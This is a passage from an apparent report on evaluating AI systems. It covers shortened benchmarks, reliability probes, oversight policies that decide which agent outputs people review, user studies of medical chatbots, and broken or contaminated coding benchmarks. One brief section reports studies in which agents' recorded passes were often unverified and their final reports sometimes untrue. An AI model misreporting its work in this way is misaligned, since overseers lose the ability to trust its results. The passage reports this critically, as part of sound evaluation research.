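estimate = sample score + (share of items not run) × (average prediction for items not run − average prediction for items run)

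Suppose a model scores 80% on a tenth of the items, and the predictions average 78% for those items and 75% for the others. The sampled items were probably a little easier than the rest, so the estimate is 80 + 0.9 × (75 − 78), or 77.3%. If the predictions are too low by the same amount everywhere, the error cancels out.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, found the same pattern with other methods. They tested five shifts between source models and test models: from low-scoring to high-scoring, from high-scoring to low-scoring, from mid-scoring to both extremes, from one set of model families to another, and from older to newer. In all five, plain random sampling had a lower average error than every method that learned from past results, except their own.

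BenchPress seems to contradict this. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, using for each a table that contained only earlier models. With five of the new model's scores revealed, the median error was 4.83 points, only slightly worse than in the ordinary test. With ten revealed, it fell to 2.57 points.

The two tests involve different tasks. A later model is not always a stronger one, and the 27 include small, cheap models such as GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano. BenchPress also starts with much more information, since it receives the new model's results on five complete benchmarks. The revealed scores again count as errors of zero, which matters most in the test with ten revealed scores, because some models had fewer than 25 known scores in all. For Grok 3 Beta, ten of the 21 "predictions" were revealed scores, which largely explains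 its median error of half a point.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their predictions for new models were better when the table included recent models or one with a similar profile. They say BenchPress is not meant for a much stronger model with no comparable peer. The test on later releases therefore supports using it for a model comparable to existing ones, but gives little assurance about one that is much stronger.

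A developer with a new flagship is in that position, because the release is newsworthy only if the model beats the source models, whose results are on file. The regression method would tend to underrate the new model, and a developer testing for dangerous abilities could wrongly conclude that it falls below a threshold. A random sample is safer in this case. The risk is lower for an adopter choosing among models that have been on the market for months, since the source models probably include close relatives of every candidate. In either case, if a candidate passes almost every item in a carefully chosen subset, the team should distrust the prediction and run more items.

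### A safer random sample

Random sampling has its own weakness, which is that a team draws only one sample and may be unlucky. Ling and colleagues show that most random subsets give small errors while a few give large ones. Models tend to fail on the same items, so a subset that happens to be easy raises all their scores together. When many models take the test, the typical size of this shared error is about:

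σ × √ρ × √((N − k) / (k(N − 1)))

When every model is tested on the same subset of k = 100 items from a benchmark of N = 1,000, the error their scores share is about 2 points, assuming the spread of a model's results across items is σ = 0.4 and the correlation between models is ρ = 0.3. Testing more models doesn't reduce this error. It has little effect on rankings because it moves every model's score in the same direction, but it can lift a system above a fixed pass mark that it would miss on the full test.

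The researchers' remedy, BestRand (November 2026), has four steps:

1. Draw a random pool four times the size of the subset, and run five existing models, called probes, on it.
2. Calculate each probe's average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random subsets from the pool and calculate the probes' averages on each. This needs no further model runs.
4. Keep the subset on which the probes' averages come closest to their averages on the pool.

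The method discards subsets that are unusually easy or hard for the probes and picks at random from the rest. On 70 benchmarks, it halved the risk of an unusually large error compared with the average of three strong alternatives. It reduced the average error by less: with a tenth of the items, the error fell from 3.2 to 2.7 points on text benchmarks and from 5.5 to 4.8 on agent benchmarks. In the main comparison, every method had only five source models to learn from, which favours simple methods. When Ling and colleagues supplied hundreds or thousands of source models, the best of the other methods caught up.

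If every answer costs the same, BestRand saves money only once a team has tested at least three models. To choose 100 items from 1,000, it needs five probes to answer 400 items each. That makes 2,000 answers, twice as many as running one candidate on the full benchmark. The method suits a team that re-tests after every change, can use cheap probes, or already has the probes' results.

### What agreement with the benchmark is worth

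In all of these experiments, the benchmark score counts as the correct answer. Yauney and colleagues went slightly further by choosing items from half of each benchmark and checking the ranking on the other half. Subsets drawn from a whole benchmark did almost as well there, so they had captured more than the quirks of particular items. But both halves came from the same source. If a benchmark poorly predicts how a system will behave with customers, a subset that perfectly reproduces its scores will have the same flaw.

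Shortening a benchmark can make it worse for a release decision even when the predicted score is accurate. An item that every source model passes does not distinguish between them, so a method that selects informative items will leave it out. Suppose all the insurer's earlier assistants correctly answered that a basic policy excludes flood damage. The method would drop that question, and the insurer would not notice if the new version got it wrong. A random subset keeps such questions in proportion but will contain few of them. A few hundred items are also too few to support the insurer's 0.1% claim.

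Predicting one benchmark's score from others works least well where a release team would most like to use it. Of the 132 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos could compare with others, a safety suite had the weakest link to any other benchmark. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, was also among the five hardest to infer. Both results rest on limited public data, but they fit the general pattern. BenchPress predicts well when a score depends mainly on general ability, and a more able model is not necessarily more careful about what it promises a customer.

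With a median error of 4 points, the insurer would struggle to distinguish a system that fails on one question in a thousand from one that fails on one in 25. The same error does little harm earlier in the process, when the insurer is narrowing ten possible models to two. The insurer can use a shortened benchmark for that step and spend the time saved on questions from its own customers.

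## Experiments that test reliability directly: small probe sets and qualification for one job

A shortened benchmark can't be a better guide to performance in use than the full benchmark, so some researchers have designed small tests that measure reliability directly. MicroProbe uses about a hundred general prompts to give any model a single reliability score. READY takes nearly the opposite approach, testing whether one system, with people checking part of its output, is good enough for one job.

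### A single score from a hundred prompts

Bansal and Gangwani (2025), in *MicroProbe*, propose replacing a test of a thousand or more examples with 100 prompts, 20 from each of five areas: facts, logical reasoning, ethical questions, ambiguous requests and edge cases. The model answers each prompt five times. The program then calculates three quantities for each prompt:

consistency = 0.4 × overlap in words + 0.4 × similarity in word frequencies + 0.2 × similarity in length and structure

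confidence = e^(average log-probability of the five answers)

uncertainty = standard deviation of the five log-probabilities

The probability is the one that the model assigns to its own answer. The final score combines the averages over all prompts:

score = w₁ × consistency + w₂ × confidence + w₃ × HCR − λ × uncertainty

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, and λ sets the penalty for uncertainty. The paper never defines HCR.

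Bansal and Gangwani report that models scored 23.5% higher on prompts chosen this way than on random prompts. Their two main tables imply slightly smaller gains, of 21.1% and 23.3%, and the gain was only 4.2% on prompts about healthcare, finance and law. They also claim the method keeps 95% of a traditional test's coverage and costs 90% less. Three AI safety researchers gave the chosen prompts an average rating of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.14 for random ones.

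### Why a higher score does not mean a better test

Bansal and Gangwani tested the same models on both sets of prompts. GPT-2 scored 0.186 on the chosen prompts and 0.145 on the random ones, although its reliability had not changed. They do not report an independent measure, such as the failure rate on a much larger test, that would show which score was more accurate. The chosen prompts may have been easier, since prompts that were better at exposing failures should have lowered the score.

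The formula has a problem too. The method chooses the weights that give the highest possible score. Because the score is a weighted sum and the weights must add up to 1, the best choice is always to put the whole weight on the largest component and none on the others. In the paper's detailed results, that component is HCR, the undefined one:

| Prompts | Consistency | Confidence | HCR | Uncertainty | Published score | λ needed to produce that score |
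|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.128 | 0.313 | 0.540 | 0.387 | 0.266 | 0.71 |
| MicroProbe | 0.185 | 0.420 | 0.735 | 0.280 | 0.328 | 1.45 |

With all the weight on HCR, the random prompts' score would be 0.540 − 0.387λ, which equals the published 0.266 only if λ is 0.71. The other row requires a λ twice as large, so the published scores can't come from the stated method with a single penalty λ. A reader can't tell how Bansal and Gangwani calculated them.

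Their theoretical argument concerns entropy, a measure of how evenly things are spread over categories. Five equal groups of prompts have the maximum entropy, log₂ 5 or 2.32 bits, and they put typical random sampling at 2.01 bits. But an even spread does not necessarily reveal the most failures. Suppose edge cases are one of the five groups, and a model fails on 10% of them and never fails elsewhere. A hundred prompts split evenly across the groups would reveal two failures on average, while a hundred edge cases would reveal ten despite having zero entropy.

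The 90% saving comes from running fewer prompts, so a random sample of the same size would save just as much. The claim about coverage is untested, because the paper gives no count of the kinds of failure that either set of prompts found. The experiments were also small, with 40 to 50 prompts per condition and only GPT-2-class models of at most 774 million parameters. Bansal and Gangwani acknowledge that they have not tried the method on larger models.

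### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

A score based on consistency and confidence takes little work to produce because it needs no answer key. But a model that confidently repeats the same mistake will score well. The insurer's assistant would get a perfect consistency score if it wrongly told a customer five times, in the same words, that a basic policy covers flood damage.

Word overlap is also a crude way to compare meanings, because the assistant can score as more consistent when it contradicts itself than when it rephrases a claim. "The policy covers flood damage" and "The policy excludes flood damage" share four of their six distinct words, an overlap of 67%. "The policy covers flood damage" and "Yes, you are insured against floods" have no words in common.

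Comparing final answers avoids the wording problem but still misses errors that the model repeats. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions with known answers. They varied each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options or translating the question, and measured how often the answer stayed the same. Of the wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, and in 78% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

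Highly consistent answers were still more reliable, with an error rate of about 6%, compared with 34% for the others. A team can therefore use disagreement between repeated answers to find doubtful cases, but agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right. Adding a second model only partly solves this, because both models confidently made the same mistakes about 3.5 times as often as they would have by chance.

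Other studies found similarly weak links between a model's self-consistency and its correctness. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), the correlation was positive in all twelve comparisons but never exceeded 0.6. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that, among models with the same benchmark score, the more self-consistent ones were more vulnerable to medical mistakes.

The problem may be worse for models that reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, leaving the models otherwise unchanged. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model were identical rose from 38% to 51% with reasoning on. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, although the models also made fewer errors. With reasoning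 off, the smaller model's high-probability answers were more likely to be correct than its low-probability ones, but with reasoning on they were less likely to be correct. MicroProbe's confidence component could therefore reward a reasoning model's wrong answers.

The useful part of MicroProbe is that it deliberately covers different kinds of failure. If a kind of question makes up 1% of use, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, whereas a team that plans its test can include 20. Each question needs a known answer, or at least a rule for marking it. Even 20 clean results are compatible with a 14% failure rate on that kind of question, by the formula for clean tests.

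### Measuring the reliability of agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy. It takes four properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve measures for them. The team tested 15 models on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each model ran every task five times.

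| Property | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Compared the outcomes, actions and costs of the five runs | Low consistency of outcomes in all models; similar kinds of action, but in a varying order |
| Robustness | Introduced tool faults, changed data formats and reworded the instructions | Most models coped well with faults and new formats, but some did much worse after rewording |
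| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Stated confidence came closer to the real success rate in recent models, but did not always separate successes from failures |
| Safety | Had a model look for broken rules and grade their severity | Recent leading models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations |

For consistency of outcomes, they average this quantity over all tasks:

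(2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent succeeds in all five runs and 0.36 if it succeeds in four. Five failures also score 1, so a team has to read this measure alongside the success rate. Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. A task with an even chance of success should score 0, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average.

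Robustness is the success rate under disturbance divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9, the same as one that falls from 20% to 18%. The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) considers ambiguous instructions, randomness and changing plans as other possible causes of this variation. A team can fix ambiguous instructions without changing the model.

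The finding about slow progress needs some caution because it comes from only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and only 26 τ-bench tasks remained after the researchers excluded those with known errors. The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which now have successors. The latest models may be steadier, since in the test of business tasks described earlier, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell fairly little between single attempts and 20 in a row.

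A recorded success may also be undeserved. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined 84 passes by agents on long professional tasks. They checked whether the grader would give the same mark again, the agent had really worked out the answer, its final report was true, and the result stayed in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five runs. Only 19 passes met all four conditions. The researchers counted a pass as unverified if they couldn't re-run the grader, so the other 65 were not all false, but a release team would have had good reason to recheck them.

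Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable working on its own. If a person can check only some of the output, the team needs a way to pick out the doubtful cases, and predictability matters most for doing so.

### Qualifying a system for one job

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, built a test around that choice. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluation services to AI developers and so has an interest in demand for this kind of test. Their method, READY, tests an agent together with an oversight policy, the rule that says which outputs a person must review. It has six steps:

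1. Define the job and collect cases that represent it.
2. Write a rule for what counts as success on a case.
3. Set a reliability target for the agent and its reviewers together.
4. Run the agent on every case and record its stated confidence.
5. On half the cases, the development set, find the cheapest oversight policy that meets the target.
6. Freeze the policy and test it on the other half, the held-out cases.

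In the simplest policy, the system accepts an output if the agent's confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise sends it to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the success rate on those cases, and h is the success rate on the cases people review. If each review costs the same, the cheapest policy is the one with the fewest reviews. The agent finishes its work before the decision to review, so one set of runs is enough to compare every threshold. If people could step in halfway through a task, the team would have to run the agent again for each policy.

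The team picks the threshold that looks best on the development set, and part of that advantage may be luck. It therefore needs to test the policy on held-out cases, which had no influence on the choice. If the policy fails on them and the team adjusts it, those cases are no longer held out, so the team needs new ones for the next attempt.

### The clinical-audit study

Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on audits of hospital records. In one type, the agent decides whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the record, applies a published medical standard and answers yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". An answer counts as a success if it matches the reference verdict. The study covered 16 agent systems and 750 cases, split at random into two sets of 375.

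The target was 76%, and the researchers assumed that people would correctly resolve 90% of the cases sent to them. They chose each threshold to reach 81% on the development set, which left a margin of five points. A system qualified if the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, calculated on the held-out cases, was at least 76%. Five of the systems show the range of results:

| System | Accuracy alone, development set | Share sent to people, held-out set | Estimated reliability | Lower limit | Share sent to people if they never err |
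|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% (fails) | 10.9% (still fails) |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 27.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 33.6% |

Sonnet 5's threshold sent 111 of the 375 held-out cases to people and accepted the agent's verdicts on the other 264, of which 221 were right. Adding the assumed 90% success on the 111 reviewed cases gives (221 + 99.9) / 375, or 85.6%. The success rate on accepted cases could reasonably be as low as 79.5%, which would lower the total to 82.6%. Sonnet 5 therefore qualified, although 43 of the 375 cases (11.5%) received wrong verdicts that went through without review.

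In the main comparison, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy on the development set, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review. The researchers think this is because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. For a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the success 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated successes from failures (correlation −0.12).

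Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values in the study, so no threshold short of full review met the target on the development set. It qualified only because people reviewed every case. GLM-5.2's policy sent few cases to people, and its estimate was just above the target, which left no margin for statistical uncertainty.

Across all the targets the researchers tried, 95% of policies qualified with the five-point margin and only 46% without it. A policy that barely meets its target on the development set will often miss a lower limit set at the same level, even if its true reliability is adequate. The margin makes this less likely but requires extra review by the team.

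### Limits of the clinical result

The gap between how much human review Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 need depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. If reviewers resolved only 80% of cases correctly, Sonnet 5 would need review on 41.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 68.8%. If reviewers never made mistakes, the figures would be 25.6% and 27.2%. Their actual success rate is unknown because no people reviewed the escalated cases. Those cases may also be harder than average, so reviewers could do worse on them. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge this and report the lowest reviewer success rate at which each policy would still qualify, which is 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. An adopter can check its own reviewers against those figures.

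The near-tie in accuracy holds only on the development set. The paper's breakdown by verdict implies that, on the held-out cases, Sonnet 5 alone got 282 of 375 right (75.2%) and GPT-5.4 got 260 (69.3%). This gap does not affect the thresholds, which the researchers chose on the development set, but it makes the pair a weaker example of two equally accurate systems that need different amounts of review.

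Sonnet 5 could have passed the 76% test with less than 29.6% of its cases reviewed. The policy chosen for a 71% target sent only 12% of cases to people, and its lower limit on the held-out cases was 78.3%. The team couldn't have known this in advance. But review shares at a single target depend on the margin and the gaps between an agent's confidence values as well as the agent's quality, so the researchers recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

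A simpler oversight policy did about as well. It sent every "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous" verdict to a person, whatever the agent's confidence, and used the threshold only for the rest. It needed slightly less review on average, 48.9% against 53.0%, because the agents were wrong more often on those verdicts. The researchers had expected it to waste effort. Adopters should therefore try a simple rule like this before relying on stated confidence alone.

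According to the method section, the confidence interval should allow for chance variation in the share of cases sent to people, but the published calculation treats that share as fixed. This flaw in the statistical test is small, since a rough correction changes Sonnet 5's lower limit by less than half a point. A larger limitation is that the 750 cases come from 25 types of audit, with 30 patients each, and both halves contain the same types. The result therefore applies to new patients in those audits, and a hospital could not assume that it holds for another type of audit.

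It also might not hold for the same audits in another setting. Chatrath and colleagues describe the mix of verdicts as natural, but *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the data, reports that the sample was deliberately balanced to include enough difficult cases and warns against assuming that hospitals have the same mix.

The reference verdicts are a more serious concern, because most of them came from AI systems. Three systems judged each case using the full marking instructions, and the majority verdict stood. All three agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183. Clinicians decided only the 11 cases on which all three differed, though they also wrote the audit rules and checked a sample of the verdicts. Two of the three judges used GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also among the systems being tested. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 often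 shared mistakes in the financial study, so a majority of the judges could be wrong together. READY therefore partly measured agreement with a panel of AI systems.

When success also required the agent to avoid prohibited shortcuts, average review across all targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. The 76% target is low, barely above what the best systems achieved alone. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, no policy in the study could exceed 90% success, and every system needed more than 90% review to meet a target of 85%.

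The insurer could still use the procedure, with its own questions and a success rule that forbids false assurances. READY also allows a separate limit on costly failures, though the clinical study did not use one. For a limit of 0.1%, 375 held-out cases would be far too few. If the insurer's staff handled 30% of the questions and gave a false assurance in 0.5% of those, their mistakes alone would exceed that limit, at 0.15% of all questions. The insurer would therefore have to test its staff on held-out questions too, under normal workday time pressure.

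## Studies with real users and real work: do good scores carry over?

The clinical-audit study relied mostly on AI verdicts and on an assumed success rate for human reviewers. A few researchers have gone further and compared test scores with what people did with the output, mostly in programming or medicine.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified counts a software agent's change as correct if it passes a set of automated tests. In a real project, the change must also satisfy a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the code, who reads it and decides whether to merge it. In March 2026, METR reported how often maintainers would accept changes that the benchmark marks as correct. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written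 each change.

Maintainers can be fussy or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% scores 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and about 23% would have been good enough to merge. The baseline is uncertain because it rests on 47 changes, so the true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The adjusted gap would then be between about 15 and 29 points, which means the benchmark scores would be higher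 than the adjusted merge rates across the whole range.

Some of the rejected changes did not fix the fault or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of acceptable changes hardly rose, but many attempts that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models, but pass rates don't measure such differences in quality.

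METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the agents can do. Each agent had only one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise the work after feedback, and better instructions might remove many of the complaints. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since. The gap matters most to a team that merges whatever passes the tests without an engineer's review.

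### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

The largest experiment on whether medical scores carry over to ordinary users comes from Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios to act out, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each participant chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search.

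When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the controls did. About 43% of people chose the right course of action, with no significant difference between the groups.

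| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions in a user's final answer, on average (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

Command R+ did worst when tested alone, best in conversation with users, and worst again in users' final written answers. The intervals for those final answers overlap too much to rank the models, but anyone who had chosen Llama 3 for its 99.2% score would have gained nothing from that choice.

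To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely and found that 16 users had opened with only part of the relevant information. Two users described symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Users also did little better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions that users listed were correct.

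The researchers then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They first tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. On several scenarios, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did, and their success on a scenario had no visible relation to real users' success on it. When the task was to choose a course of action, the two were weakly related. With only ten scenarios per model, the study could have missed a modest link, but not one strong enough for a release team to rely on.

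These results are out of date as an assessment of chatbots. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models have long had successors. The participants were also pretending to be ill. But newer models do not automatically give better advice. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and saw no overall improvement from older to newer ones. The best model was right 74% of the time, even though the test involved no users who could misunderstand its advice.

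### Later trials, including some that found benefit

People with medical training seem to get more out of the models. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model's help put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with help were right, compared with none of the others.

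Help of this kind can mislead users when the model is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 doctors who assess skin conditions made 736 decisions with a model's help. The researchers did not tell them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they should not have. An average improvement can therefore hide cases of false reliance, which a release team has to count separately.

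The strongest evidence from routine care comes from Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients without a doctor present, to work with or without an AI tool that checked their notes. The tool used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations and preferred the work of officers who had the tool. Those officers had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan.

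Patients' health did not clearly differ between the two groups. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% of those without it. The two groups drew patients from the 16 clinics in very different proportions. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The uncertainty range runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the tool may have helped a little or not at all.

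The officers often did not take the advice. Experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 serious warnings from the tool as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet officers fully followed only 19.5% of them. A test of the tool alone would have measured the quality of the warnings but not whether officers followed them. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, gives another reason in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*: many patients in primary care would recover anyway, so even much better reasoning may hardly change their outcomes. The trial was also too small to show whether the tool reduces failures. Its best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. By the earlier formula for separate samples, detecting a fall of that size, from 2.0% to 1.5%, takes about 10,800 patients in each group, more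 than twice as many as the trial had.

Google has tested a newer kind of chatbot on real patients, though without a comparison group. The chatbot interviewed 98 people at a Boston clinic up to five days before their appointments, while doctors watched each conversation. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that the doctors never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. Having no stops in 98 conversations is encouraging, but the true rate of stops could still be about 3%.

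Simulated patients predicted real results better in a Chinese trial than they had in Oxford. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had 2,113 people consult a chatbot, half of them after watching short videos on how to use it. Raters who read the conversations scored people's awareness of their health needs at 2.95 with the videos and 2.34 without, a gain of 0.61. An earlier experiment with simulated patients had correctly predicted that the videos would help, but its predicted gain of 1.25 was about twice the real one. The simulation also could not reveal that poor network coverage would disrupt consultations in mountainous areas. When the team tried the chatbot there, only four of ten people completed a consultation, and engineers had to rework the software before the trial.

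### Where the loss occurs

Raman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues have tried to divide up the fall in the Oxford experiment. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026), they treat the gap between a score and performance in use as a sum of losses, one for each assumption that the test makes and real use breaks. They start from the models' score on the doctors' complete scenarios and drop one assumption at a time:

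| Condition | Relevant condition named | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers the doctors' full scenario | 95% | – |
| Model answers one message in the user's own words | 83% | 12 points |
| Model and user hold a conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| User decides what to write down | 34% | 30 points |

A better benchmark could reproduce the first two losses, 31 points in total, by using patients' own words and full conversations. The last 30 points depend on what people do with the advice, so no test of the model's output can measure them. The size of each loss depends on the order in which the researchers dropped the assumptions, and all the figures come from one experiment with old models, so the breakdown is more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating losses in another product.

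Raman and colleagues want every benchmark to come with a card stating details such as who wrote the items, whether each item contains all the necessary information, and whether a person or the model makes the final decision. The insurer could fill in such a card for its own test. Suppose its staff wrote complete questions that always name the customer's policy. Real customers often won't know which policy they have. The assistant might correctly tell a customer with the basic policy that the premium policy covers flood damage. A grader would pass that answer, but the customer might leave believing he is insured against floods. Replaying old conversations would show how real customers word their questions, but not how they would react to a new answer.

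The assistant could ask which policy the customer has before it answers. *Towards Better Health Conversations*, a 2025 study by Google researchers, suggests that people would accept this. It found that lay users valued a health chatbot that asked for missing context, even when they had to wait several turns for an answer.

### Flawed items and contaminated ones

Scores can also mislead because of faults in the test itself. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 public coding tasks, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. A program flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and experienced engineers then examined more closely. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final judgement, counted 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers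 counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken.

The audit found four kinds of fault. Three make a model look worse than it is. Some tests reject working code because they demand details that the instructions never mention, some instructions leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce, and some instructions point the model towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth makes a model look better than it is, because some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes.

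Leading models' scores on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of the top score, so at least 10 points came from broken ones. On those, the best model either passed weak tests with incorrect solutions or met requirements it was never given. Broken tasks could account for up to 30 points of the 57-point rise, but at least 27 points must have come from sound ones, so the models did improve. A difference of a few points near the top, however, is weak evidence of which model writes better software.

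A model can sometimes meet an unstated requirement because it has seen the answer. A benchmark is contaminated when its items or their solutions are in a model's training data. Coding benchmarks are especially prone to contamination because they take their tasks from the history of software projects, and anyone can read how the developers of a public project solved them. OpenAI found both contamination and design faults in SWE-bench Verified, and concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. An adopter can largely avoid contamination by writing its test from its own recent, unpublished work and keeping those cases off the public internet. This doesn't prevent flawed items, but an engineer who reads a few dozen failures and as many passes will find out fairly quickly whether the test checks for the right thing.

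### The dispute over clinical release

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues argue in *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) that hospitals and developers should use benchmarks to find promising systems, but never to justify deploying one. They point out that many health AI systems did well on past records and then failed in practice, while others with modest scores helped patients. They call for more prospective studies, which follow patients from the time a system comes into use, and for policies that reward developers for running them.

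An obvious objection is that trials take too long. The Oxford results were published in 2026 but cover models from 2024. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and was published in June 2026, when GPT-4o was several generations old. If clinics could adopt a new version only after it had its own trial, they would always be using outdated models, some of them less safe than their replacements.

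Raman and colleagues suggest that a team first check the assumptions that need only a small sample of real conversations, and save its studies of people for the assumptions that matter most and that earlier research has not settled. The team can also measure a substitute for the final outcome, as drug regulators sometimes do, if there is good evidence that the substitute tracks patients' health. That condition is hard to meet. Experts' ratings of the notes in Kenya clearly improved, but treatment failures did not clearly fall. Raman and colleagues also describe a trial by Abaluck and others in which health workers liked the notes they wrote with AI help but became no better at choosing which patients to test for diseases such as malaria.

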